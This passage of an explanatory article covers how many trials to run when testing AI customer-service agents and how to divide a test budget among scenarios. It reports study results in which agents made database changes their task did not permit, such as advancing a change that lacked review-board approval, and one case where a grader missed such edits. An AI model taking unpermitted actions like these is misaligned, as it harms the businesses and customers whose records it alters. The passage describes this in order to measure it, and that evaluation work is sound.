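The number of new tasks that repeats can replace depends on how the agent's failures are distributed, which the team doesn't know in advance. Suppose the agent fails 1% of refund requests and the team runs 300 trials. The table gives the chance that all 300 pass and the team wrongly approves the agent.

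| Test | Every task fails 1% of the time | 5% of tasks fail 20% of the time | 1% of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, one trial each | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 tasks, 3 trials each | 5% | 8% | 37% |
| 20 tasks, 15 trials each | 5% | 37% | 82% |
| 1 task, 300 trials | 5% | 95% | 99% |

With 300 randomly drawn tasks, every trial has a 1% chance of failing no matter how the failures are distributed across tasks, so the risk of a wrong approval stays at 5%. With 20 tasks, the risk ranges from 5% to 82%, depending on how the failures are distributed. A low ceiling therefore requires about as many tasks as trials, unless the team has good evidence that failures are spread evenly across tasks.

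The tasks also have to be a random sample of the tasks in the scenario. A team with a deployed agent can draw them from last month's refund requests, which is less work than inventing 299 tasks.

### Failures that come and go

Repeated trials still matter for identifying dangerous tasks, because an agent may do harm on a task only occasionally. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured this with AgentRelBench, a tool that compares the whole database before and after each run and flags any change the task didn't permit. The grading doesn't use a language model.

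Nine models attempted 20 customer-service and IT tasks, with 8 to 32 runs per task and 2,128 runs in total. In one task, the agent is asked to reopen an incident and advance a change to a computer system. The change requires approval from a review board, but no approval is on record. The agent should therefore reopen the incident and decline to advance the change.

On the approval task, models from all six families tested caused damage. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did so in 5 of 32 runs, and Llama 3.3 70B in 12 of 16. But no model caused damage in every run of any task. A single run of Opus 4.6 would show no damage 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

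Khurdi also averaged this miss rate over model-task pairs where damage occurred at least once. For the four models used to develop the tests, a single run would miss the damage an average of 80% of the time across 13 pairs. For three models held out until the design was final, the average was 57.5% across five pairs.

The second figure is weaker evidence. Khurdi set a criterion in advance that the "pooled" miss rate on these models should exceed 50%, but didn't specify how to weight the pairs. Counting each pair equally gives 57.5%, but weighting each pair by its number of damaging runs gives 49.4%, which falls short of the criterion. The figure is also based on only five pairs, fewer than the planned minimum of eight. The paper discloses both problems and presents the figure as descriptive, not as confirmation.

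Even the 80% is rough, since it comes from eight runs per pair. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each caused damage in 3 of 8 early runs of the approval task, but in later batches of 16 runs, Llama caused damage 12 times and Qwen once. The 80% probably also understates how often a single run misses a danger, because the average includes only pairs in which damage appeared at least once. A pair with a true damage rate of 2% has an 85% chance of showing no damage in eight runs and being left out.

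The rates don't carry over to ordinary work, since Khurdi designed most of the tasks to provoke intermittent damage. They also don't rule out tasks that an agent fails every time. There were none among the five pairs, but such tasks could still make up as much as 45% of damaging ones.

Khurdi concludes that tests before release can't certify an agent that takes actions, and proposes checking each irreversible step while the agent is working. This conclusion goes further than the data. If an agent caused damage on 16% of a random sample of refund tasks, a 299-trial test would almost certainly reject it. The results do show that one clean run on a dangerous task is poor evidence of safety. The proposed check would be most useful where the ceiling on the failure rate is too low to test with a practical number of trials.

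DeepSeek V3.2 passed the benchmark's original grader in all 32 runs of the approval task, yet caused damage in four of them. The grader checked only whether the agent had reopened the incident and left the status of the change alone, so it missed edits elsewhere in the database. For refunds, a similar grader might confirm that the right customer was paid but miss a second payment to someone else.

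### Testing by use and by risk

Software engineers faced the same choice between common and critical functions long before AI agents. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) gave a systematic way to build an *operational profile*, which describes how often customers use each function of a program. Testers then test the most-used functions most, so that if they run out of time, they have at least covered what customers do most.

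Dividing test cases by use alone can leave a critical function untested. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives the usage profile of a call-forwarding service based on an AT&T project. Processing fax calls makes up 15% of use and gets 15% of the test cases. Recovering from a hardware failure has a probability of 0.000001. Musa's later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, gives the same service 500 test cases. If these were divided by use alone, hardware recovery would get 0.0005 of a test case, which rounds to none.

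Musa therefore adjusts the profile for criticality. In the 1999 paper, the tests that follow each significant change include every critical operation. The later article bases test frequencies "primarily on use" and adjusts them for critical operations, but leaves the tester to decide by how much. Williams and Musa would let a tester skip an operation only if it is both very rare and non-critical.

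Testing critical functions more often than customers use them skews the raw pass rate, though. In statistical testing, as Strigini and Littlewood define it, each case is as likely to come up as it would be in actual use, so the results estimate reliability directly. If the retail chain runs 299 trials on refunds, 59 on order changes and 14 on opening hours, refunds make up 80% of the trials but only 10% of customers' requests, and the raw pass rate would mostly reflect refunds. To estimate the overall pass rate, the team has to weight each scenario's pass rate by its share of requests.

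Current guidance for language-model products emphasizes risk but leaves sample size largely to judgment. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts risks into six categories, such as factual errors, privacy leaks and instability after updates, and matches each with types of test. Privacy risks are tested with leakage tests, for example, and instability by repeating the same tests over time. The categories help a team decide what to test, but not how many trials to run. Anthropic similarly advises teams to prioritize user-reported failures by impact.

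Microsoft's *Agent Evaluation in Copilot Studio*, a guide for companies that build their own agents, says the highest-risk scenarios deserve the most attention. A single failure in one of them is enough reason to act, whereas elsewhere a team should look for repeated failures. Yet the guide suggests only one to three prompts for a category of high-risk requests, the same as for an ordinary scenario. If an agent passes all three, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%. An agent that fails 5% of the time would fail at least one of the three only 14% of the time.

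The guide's small samples suit its main purpose of helping beginners find and fix obvious faults. Microsoft describes the results as supporting evidence for a release, not a rigid pass mark. But a company that used three prompts to approve an agent to handle refunds would rely almost entirely on its prior opinion of the agent.

### Wrong and manipulated ratings

These trial numbers depend on the criticality rating, which is a judgment. According to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, a team can set a scenario's test priority by averaging its frequency and criticality ratings or by taking the higher of the two. The second method often suits life- or mission-critical systems. Refunds, for example, are rare but highly critical, so they get a medium priority if the team averages the ratings and a high priority if it takes the higher one.

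Ratings can also depend on uncertain estimates of loss. If each wrong answer about opening hours cost the retail chain 14 in lost sales instead of 1, the 30 failures per 1,000 requests would cost 420, slightly more than the 400 from refunds.

A single rating may not fit every failure in a scenario. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the example of a traffic-light recognition program, for which mistaking red for green is dangerous but mistaking green for red only worsens performance. Similarly, refunding the wrong customer is worse than asking the right one for an unnecessary receipt. A team could set a 1% ceiling for wrong payments and a higher one for unnecessary questions.

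The number of people affected matters too. Khurdi rated severity by the tool the agent used, and reassigning a support case counted as low. In one run, an agent wrongly reassigned 189 cases at once, and the run was still rated low because the scale didn't include the number of cases. Ratings based on what the customer asked for can also understate the possible harm. An agent that answers a question about opening hours may still have access to the refund tool, and misusing it could do far more harm than sending a customer on a wasted trip.

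A team under pressure to release also has an incentive to lower a rating. If the chain reclassified refunds from critical to important, the ceiling would rise from 1% to 5% and the test would shrink from 299 clean trials to 59. An agent that fails 2% of refunds would then have a 30% chance of approval, up from 0.2%. Moving difficult refunds into a separate "special cases" scenario with a higher ceiling would have a similar effect without changing the rating. Both would be harder if someone outside the release team set the ratings and scenario boundaries.

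If the team instead rated all 20 scenarios as critical, with a 1% ceiling on the failure rate in each, it would need 5,980 trials without a failure. An agent that fails 0.2% of the time in each scenario would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of passing them all.

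## How should a fixed budget be divided among scenarios?

Suppose the retail chain has a budget of 600 trials for a new release. Refunds make up 10% of customers' requests, order changes 30% and questions about opening hours 60%. Based on earlier tests, the team expects the release to pass 95% of refunds, 85% of order changes and 90% of opening-hours questions. Each trial uses a different task, drawn at random from past requests.

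The best way to divide the budget depends on the team's goal, which may be to estimate the overall pass rate, estimate the harm that failures will cause, make a decision about refunds, or list faults to fix.

### One pass rate from several scenarios

A *stratum* is a group of tasks that a team samples and reports separately. Here, each scenario is a stratum. The *stratified estimate* of the overall pass rate is the average of the scenarios' observed pass rates, weighted by each scenario's share of requests, w. If the observed pass rates equal the expected ones, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 89%.

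Multiplying a pass rate by w multiplies its squared error by w². The scenarios' trials are independent, so the variances add up:

variance = Σ w²σ²/n,

where n is the number of trials in a scenario and σ² = p(1 − p) is the variance of one of them. (If the team ran each task several times, n would be the number of tasks, and B + W/N would replace p(1 − p).)

The weights matter whenever the mix of trials differs from the mix of requests. Suppose the team tests the same release twice, first with 42 refunds, 208 order changes and 350 opening-hours questions, and then with 250, 246 and 104. Dividing total passes by total trials gives about 88.6% the first time and 90.0% the second. The agent appears to improve by 1.4 points, although only the mix of trials has changed. The stratified estimate is about 89% both times.

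Pooling can also hide a fault. If the opening-hours pass rate fell from 90% to 70%, the overall pass rate for customers would fall by 12 points, but the pooled pass rate in the second mix would fall by only 3.5 points.

### Neyman allocation

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for dividing a sample among strata in 1934. The rule is derived by considering how much one more trial in each stratum would improve the estimate.

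Going from n trials to n + 1 in a scenario lowers that scenario's part of the variance by w²σ²/n − w²σ²/(n + 1) = w²σ²/(n(n + 1)), which is close to w²σ²/n² when n is large. If each trial costs c, the reduction per unit of money is w²σ²/(c × n²). When this figure is higher in one scenario than in another, the team can lower the variance for free by moving money to the first scenario. At the best division, the figure is therefore the same everywhere. Taking square roots, wσ/(n√c) is the same everywhere, so

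n is proportional to wσ/√c.

A scenario gets more trials if customers use it more or if its results vary more. If its trials cost four times as much as those of an otherwise similar scenario, it gets half as many.

If all n trials cost the same, the smallest possible variance is (Σ wσ)²/n. The proportions that achieve it rarely give whole numbers of trials, but the team can start with one trial per scenario and give each further trial to the scenario where it lowers the variance most. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proves that this always produces the best whole-number division, and points out that it is the Huntington-Hill method, which the United States uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

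### Dividing the 600 trials by usage

The standard deviation σ is √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.218 for refunds, 0.357 for order changes and 0.3 for opening hours. Multiplying each by its scenario's usage share gives 0.022, 0.107 and 0.18, which add up to 0.309. Refunds therefore get 0.022/0.309, or about 7%, of the trials.

| Division | Refunds | Order changes | Opening hours | Standard error, refunds | Standard error, overall |
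|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 42 | 208 | 350 | 3.4 points | 1.26 points |
| In proportion to usage | 60 | 180 | 360 | 2.8 points | 1.27 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.5 points | 1.49 points |

Neyman allocation gives the fewest trials to refunds, the critical scenario. Refunds make up 10% of requests but get less than 10% of the trials because the agent usually passes them. In 42 refund trials, the team would expect to see about two failures, far too few to estimate the failure rate.

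Neyman allocation lowers the standard error of the overall pass rate by only about 0.01 percentage points compared with division by usage. Its advantage is large only when standard deviations differ a lot between strata, and pass rates of 85% to 95% don't make them differ enough.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a similarly small difference between Neyman and proportional allocation with real answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by the confidence the model reported. They then simulated audits in which people check 200 answers. The typical error was 2.41 points with Neyman allocation, 2.46 with allocation in proportion to group size, and 4.56 with equal numbers from each group. Equal allocation did badly because it used many checks on very small groups. The model's confidence was often wrong,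 but this did not bias the results, because the audits drew answers at random within each group and weighted the groups by size.

### Weighting by harm

Under the usage weights, a failed refund counts the same as a wrong answer about opening hours. To estimate the harm done to customers and the company, the team can multiply each usage share by a *harm weight*. Suppose it decides that a failed refund does 20 times as much harm as a wrong answer about opening hours, and a failed order change 4 times as much.

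The combined weights are then 0.1 × 20 = 2 for refunds, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for order changes and 0.6 for opening hours. Multiplying each weight by its scenario's standard deviation gives 0.436, 0.428 and 0.18. Dividing the 600 trials in proportion to these products gives about 250 to refunds, 246 to order changes and 103 to opening hours. The standard error for refunds falls from 3.4 to 1.4 points.

At the expected pass rates, 1,000 requests would cause as much harm as 340 wrong answers about opening hours. The standard error of that figure is 74 when the team allocates trials based on usage and standard deviation alone, and 43 when it also includes the harm weights. Giving each scenario 200 trials would result in a standard error of 45, so a team that can't agree on harm weights loses little precision here by dividing the budget equally.

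This division makes the overall pass rate less precise, raising its standard error from 1.3 to 1.9 points. The next table shows how the division changes with other harm weights. Its last row uses the losses from the retail chain's earlier figures.

| Harm weights | Refunds | Order changes | Opening hours | Standard error, refunds | Standard error, opening hours | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
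| 5, 2, 1 | 130 | 255 | 215 | 1.9 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 20, 4, 1 | 250 | 246 | 103 | 1.4 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 200, 20, 1 | 391 | 192 | 16 | 1.1 points | 7.5 points | 4.5 points |

The harm weights affect the number of trials each scenario gets more than they affect the precision of the result. Suppose the true losses are 200, 20 and 1, but the team used 20, 4 and 1. The standard error of the expected loss per 1,000 requests is then 308, compared with 273 for the ideal division and 686 if the team had ignored harm altogether. Rough harm weights are therefore good enough for planning, even when they are wrong by a factor of ten.

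Higher costs can reduce a heavily weighted scenario's share of the trials. If a refund trial cost four times as much as the others and the budget still covered 600 ordinary trials, the 20, 4, 1 weights would give 88 refund trials, 174 order changes and 73 opening-hours questions. Refunds would take 59% of the money but only about a quarter of the trials.

### Minimums for critical scenarios

Harm weights make the refund estimate more precise, but they don't guarantee enough trials for a decision. With a failure ceiling of 1%, the team needs 299 refund trials with no failures to approve the agent. If it runs only 250, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.19% even when all of them pass, so the team couldn't approve the agent whatever the results.

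The mismatch gets worse as the agent improves. An agent that fails 5% of refunds would almost certainly miss the ceiling anyway. Suppose the developers fix it, and the team now expects it to pass 99.8% of refunds, which is good enough to approve. The standard deviation falls from 0.218 to 0.045, and Neyman allocation with the same harm weights cuts refunds to 77 trials.

A team can fix this by first setting a minimum for each scenario, then dividing only the remaining trials by the formula. The chain's ceilings require at least 299 refund trials, 59 order-change trials and 14 opening-hours trials. With the original expected pass rates and weights of 20, 4 and 1, only refunds fall below their minimum. The team therefore raises refunds to 299 trials and divides the other 301 between order changes and opening hours in the ratio 0.428 to 0.18, which gives 212 and 89.

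With this minimum, the standard error of the expected harm stays at about 43 per 1,000 requests, because the variance changes little near the best division.

A budget of 600 trials would also cover the longer tests that allow one failure per scenario, which take 473, 93 and 22 trials, or 588 in total. Allowing two failures in the refund scenario would exceed the budget, because that test alone takes 628 trials. If the minimums exceed the budget, reducing them all in proportion would leave every scenario without a conclusive test. The team would do better to run the refund test in full and restrict what the agent may do elsewhere, or wait until it can run the remaining tests.

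### The danger of a small pilot

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the team doesn't know before the test. The obvious solution is to estimate them with a pilot and divide the remaining trials accordingly.

Suppose the pilot has 20 trials in each scenario. If the true pass rate on refunds is 95%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 refund trials will pass. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further trials to refunds. A harm weight can't prevent this, because it would be multiplied by zero.

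The mistake also biases the refund pass rate. If the team stops testing refunds after a clean pilot but runs 180 more trials after any failure, a lucky pilot leaves the estimate at 100%, while the extra trials tend to correct an unlucky one. Over many repetitions, the observed pass rate would average 96.6% instead of the true 95%, so the team would understate the failure rate by about a third.

A prior avoids the zero. With a uniform prior, the average value of p(1 − p) after x passes in n trials is

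(x + 1)(n − x + 1)/((n + 2)(n + 3)).

If all 20 pilot trials pass, the estimated variance is 21/(22 × 23) = 0.0415, which gives a standard deviation of 0.204. The true standard deviation is 0.218, so even a pilot with no failures leads to a sensible plan.

Morikawa and colleagues' method, TS-Neyman, updates the division after every trial. It starts with at least two trials in each stratum and keeps a distribution of plausible variances for each stratum. After that, before each trial, it draws one variance at random from every distribution and picks the stratum where a trial would help most if those variances were correct. A stratum with few trials has a wide distribution, so the variance drawn for it is occasionally high and it gets another trial. Choosing by random draws like this is called *Thompson sampling*.

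The researchers tested the method on simulated pass/fail results from five strata, with failure rates from 2% to 35%, and on a real program that classifies online comments. The table gives the squared error relative to what a team would get if it knew every variance in advance, for budgets of 100 to 2,000 trials.

| Method | Simulated results | Comment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.08 |
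| Equal division | 1.36 to 1.49 | 1.01 to 1.21 |
| Small pilot, then Neyman allocation | 3.8 to 37.9 | 1.3 to 15.7 |
| Neyman allocation updated after every trial, without random draws | 4.7 to 78.8 | 1.8 to 33.6 |

(Figures below 1 reflect noise in the simulations.) The last two methods treat the observed variances as the true ones and do worse than equal division at every budget. On the comment classifier, they fall further behind as the budget grows. A stratum that appears to have no variance gets few or no further trials, so its error stays the same while the ideal team's error keeps shrinking. With 2,000 trials, the last method allocated 1,506 to the stratum where the program was least confident. The ideal number was 703, and TS-Neyman allocated 695.

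On the comment classifier, Morikawa and colleagues found that TS-Neyman's squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal division. They also warn that a method designed to measure an average can neglect strata that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum allocation for each stratum.

### Adaptive allocation in tests of language models

Two other studies from 2026 estimate the variances differently. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, divide repeats among the tasks of a fixed benchmark. Their method runs a short pilot on every task and pools the results to estimate how pass rates are spread across the benchmark. It then estimates each task's variance from that spread and the task's own pilot. They tested the method on 107 combinations of a Qwen model and a set of questions.

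Compared with equal repeats, the method lowered the variance of the benchmark score by 12.8% with an average of 8 trials per task and by 33.6% with 64. Perfect knowledge of the pass rates would have lowered it by about 60%. A simpler version that used the pilot's observed variances directly lowered it by only 6% to 9%, even after the researchers had chosen its settings with hindsight. They also adapted TS-Neyman to the same problem, and its error relative to equal repeats was only 1 to 2 percentage points higher than their own method's.

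The method had higher variance than equal repeats on one combination, by up to 2.4%. That model's pass rates were below 20% or above 80% on nearly all tasks, and the short pilot couldn't show which of those tasks varied most.

Waiting for a pilot also takes time. At 8 trials per task, the adaptive test took 11% longer than the equal test, while an equal test with enough extra repeats to roughly match the adaptive test's precision took only 4% longer. At 64 trials per task, the adaptive test took 7% longer and the extra repeats took 43% longer. TS-Neyman would be slower still if each agent run took several minutes, because each trial must finish before the next can be chosen.

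These gains apply to the fixed-suite pass rate. For the population pass rate, it is usually best to run each task once when tasks are plentiful, so there are no repeat trials to divide among them.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a cheaper model instead of a pilot. The cheaper model answers every question ten times, and the method groups the questions by how much those answers disagree. People then grade the stronger model's answers to a sample of the questions, with a larger share drawn from the groups with more disagreement. The method adds a constant to each group's estimated standard deviation so that groups with little disagreement still get some of the sample.

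With 70 graded answers, the method's squared error was up to 28% lower than a simple random sample's. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers (22.9% on average) for the same precision. On one benchmark, its squared error averaged 83.7% of the random sample's, compared with 91.4% when the same groups got graded answers in proportion to their size. The simulations are noisy, since the method beat the theoretical best at one budget, but the gap between 83.7% and 91.4% is probably real.

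The saving might not carry over to agents. Liu and colleagues count only the cost of grading, and their questions have short answers that a program can extract. A cheap model can answer such questions ten times for little money, but running a cheaper refund agent ten times on every candidate task could cost more than the trials it saves.

The retail chain also has little to gain across its three scenarios. Even if the team knew the standard deviations exactly, Neyman allocation would lower the variance of the overall pass rate by only 1.6% compared with dividing trials by usage. The choice of harm weights and minimums matters far more. The team can plan with the previous release's pass rates, adjusted with a prior, and keep that plan for the whole test.

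### Estimating a rate and hunting for failures

A developer who wants to fix an agent needs examples of failures, and a random sample of a good agent's work contains few of them. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) describes this problem for image-recognition programs. Testing on inputs sampled to match expected use gives a fair estimate of accuracy, but if the program is accurate, people spend most of their time checking correct answers.

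A team can test suspicious cases more often and correct for it afterwards. One correction divides each failure by the probability of choosing that case, so a failure in a case five times as likely to be chosen counts one fifth as much. Stratified weights make the same correction for groups of cases.

Suppose a tenth of refund requests look risky, perhaps because they involve several items, and the agent fails 30% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 4.8%. The table shows what 100 refund trials would achieve.

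| Risky requests among the 100 | Expected failures found | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.0 points |
| 27 | 9.6 | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 16 | 1.9 points |
| 90 | 27.2 | 4.0 points |

Under Neyman allocation, the team tests 27 risky requests instead of 10, which doubles the number of failures found and improves the estimate. With 50, the team finds more than three times as many failures, and the estimate is still slightly better than with 10. The estimate becomes clearly worse only above 50, because too few ordinary requests remain.

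*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Statistical sampling methods showed no systematic trade-off between estimating accuracy well and finding failures early. But a model's uncertainty helped to find failures early, while measures of how unusual the model's internal response to an input was gave more robust estimates of accuracy. Results varied a lot between tasks and models, so a team should check that its "risky" label predicts failures before relying on it.

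### Fifty trials of an airline agent

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applies the hunting approach to an agent and accounts for the harm of each failure. It uses 70 customer-service tasks from the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer in 824 recorded trials, with 6 to 17 trials per task.

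Each task has an impact score that depends on what the agent should do:

- 5 if the task includes an irreversible action
- 4 if it changes records and involves a payment or a confirmation
- 3 if it changes records without either
- 1 if it only looks up information

The method estimates each task's failure rate from its past trials and from features such as whether it involves a payment. It uses Thompson sampling to draw a plausible failure rate for each task, multiplies the draw by the task's impact score, and runs the task with the highest product. If the agent fails, the method adds that task's impact score to the total.

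To compare methods, the researchers replayed the recorded trials in 30 random orders. With 50 trials, the best possible total was 250, from 50 failures with an impact of 5 each. Their method reached 215.4, or 86% of that total, while taking the tasks in turn reached 62.2, or 25%. The gap narrowed with larger budgets, to 99.7% versus 81% with 700 trials.

A simple rule achieves most of this advantage. It usually runs the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, but one time in ten it picks a task at random. With 50 trials, this rule reached 82%. The features helped only with budgets of 100 trials or fewer.

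The larger problem is that a task that fails ten times adds its impact score to the total ten times, though a developer may learn about only one fault. The published costs and failures per dollar imply that the adaptive method found about 44 failures in its 50 trials, and that taking the 70 tasks in turn found about 22. Those 22 failures came from 22 different tasks, because the first 50 trials taken in turn never repeat a task. The adaptive method can run up to 17 trials on a single task, so its 44 failures could in principle have come from only three tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

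If the goal is a list of faults to fix, it would be better to count each task's impact only once. The adaptive method might then have a much smaller lead over running the tasks in turn, or no lead at all.

The agent's failures are also unusually easy to find. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and failed about 43% of the trials when the researchers took the tasks in turn, which gives an adaptive method many failures to learn from. If an agent failed 2% of the time, 50 ordinary trials would contain about one failure, and the choice of tasks would depend almost entirely on the impact scores and the features.

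Replaying old trials is a reasonable way to compare methods cheaply, but all 30 replays shuffle the same 824 results. The paper's small p-values therefore show that the ranking doesn't depend on the order of the trials, not that it would hold for another agent or set of tasks. The reported fivefold gain per dollar also leaves out the cost of running the agent, because the records include only the cost of the simulated customer.

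The study illustrates why a team can't estimate a pass rate from trials chosen to find failures. The adaptive method's 50 trials included about 6 passes, a raw pass rate of roughly 13%, although the agent passed about 57% of the trials when it took the tasks in turn. Treating the tasks that the method rarely chose as safe would also be a mistake, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call them unexamined rather than verified safe. Even the 24 of 70 tasks that never failed in the recorded trials could be unsafe, because a task with a 5% failure rate would pass ten trials in a row 60% of the time.

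The retail chain could set separate budgets for finding failures and measuring the agent. It might use 100 of its 600 trials to look for failures while the agent is still in development, with most of them on different refund and order-change tasks. Fixing the faults creates a new release, which the team then needs to measure on fresh, randomly drawn tasks. Of the remaining 500 trials, refunds keep their minimum of 299, order changes get about 142, and opening hours get about 59. The standard error of the expected harm rises modestly, from 43 to 50 per 1,000 requests, but the team gets a chance to repair the agent before measuring it.
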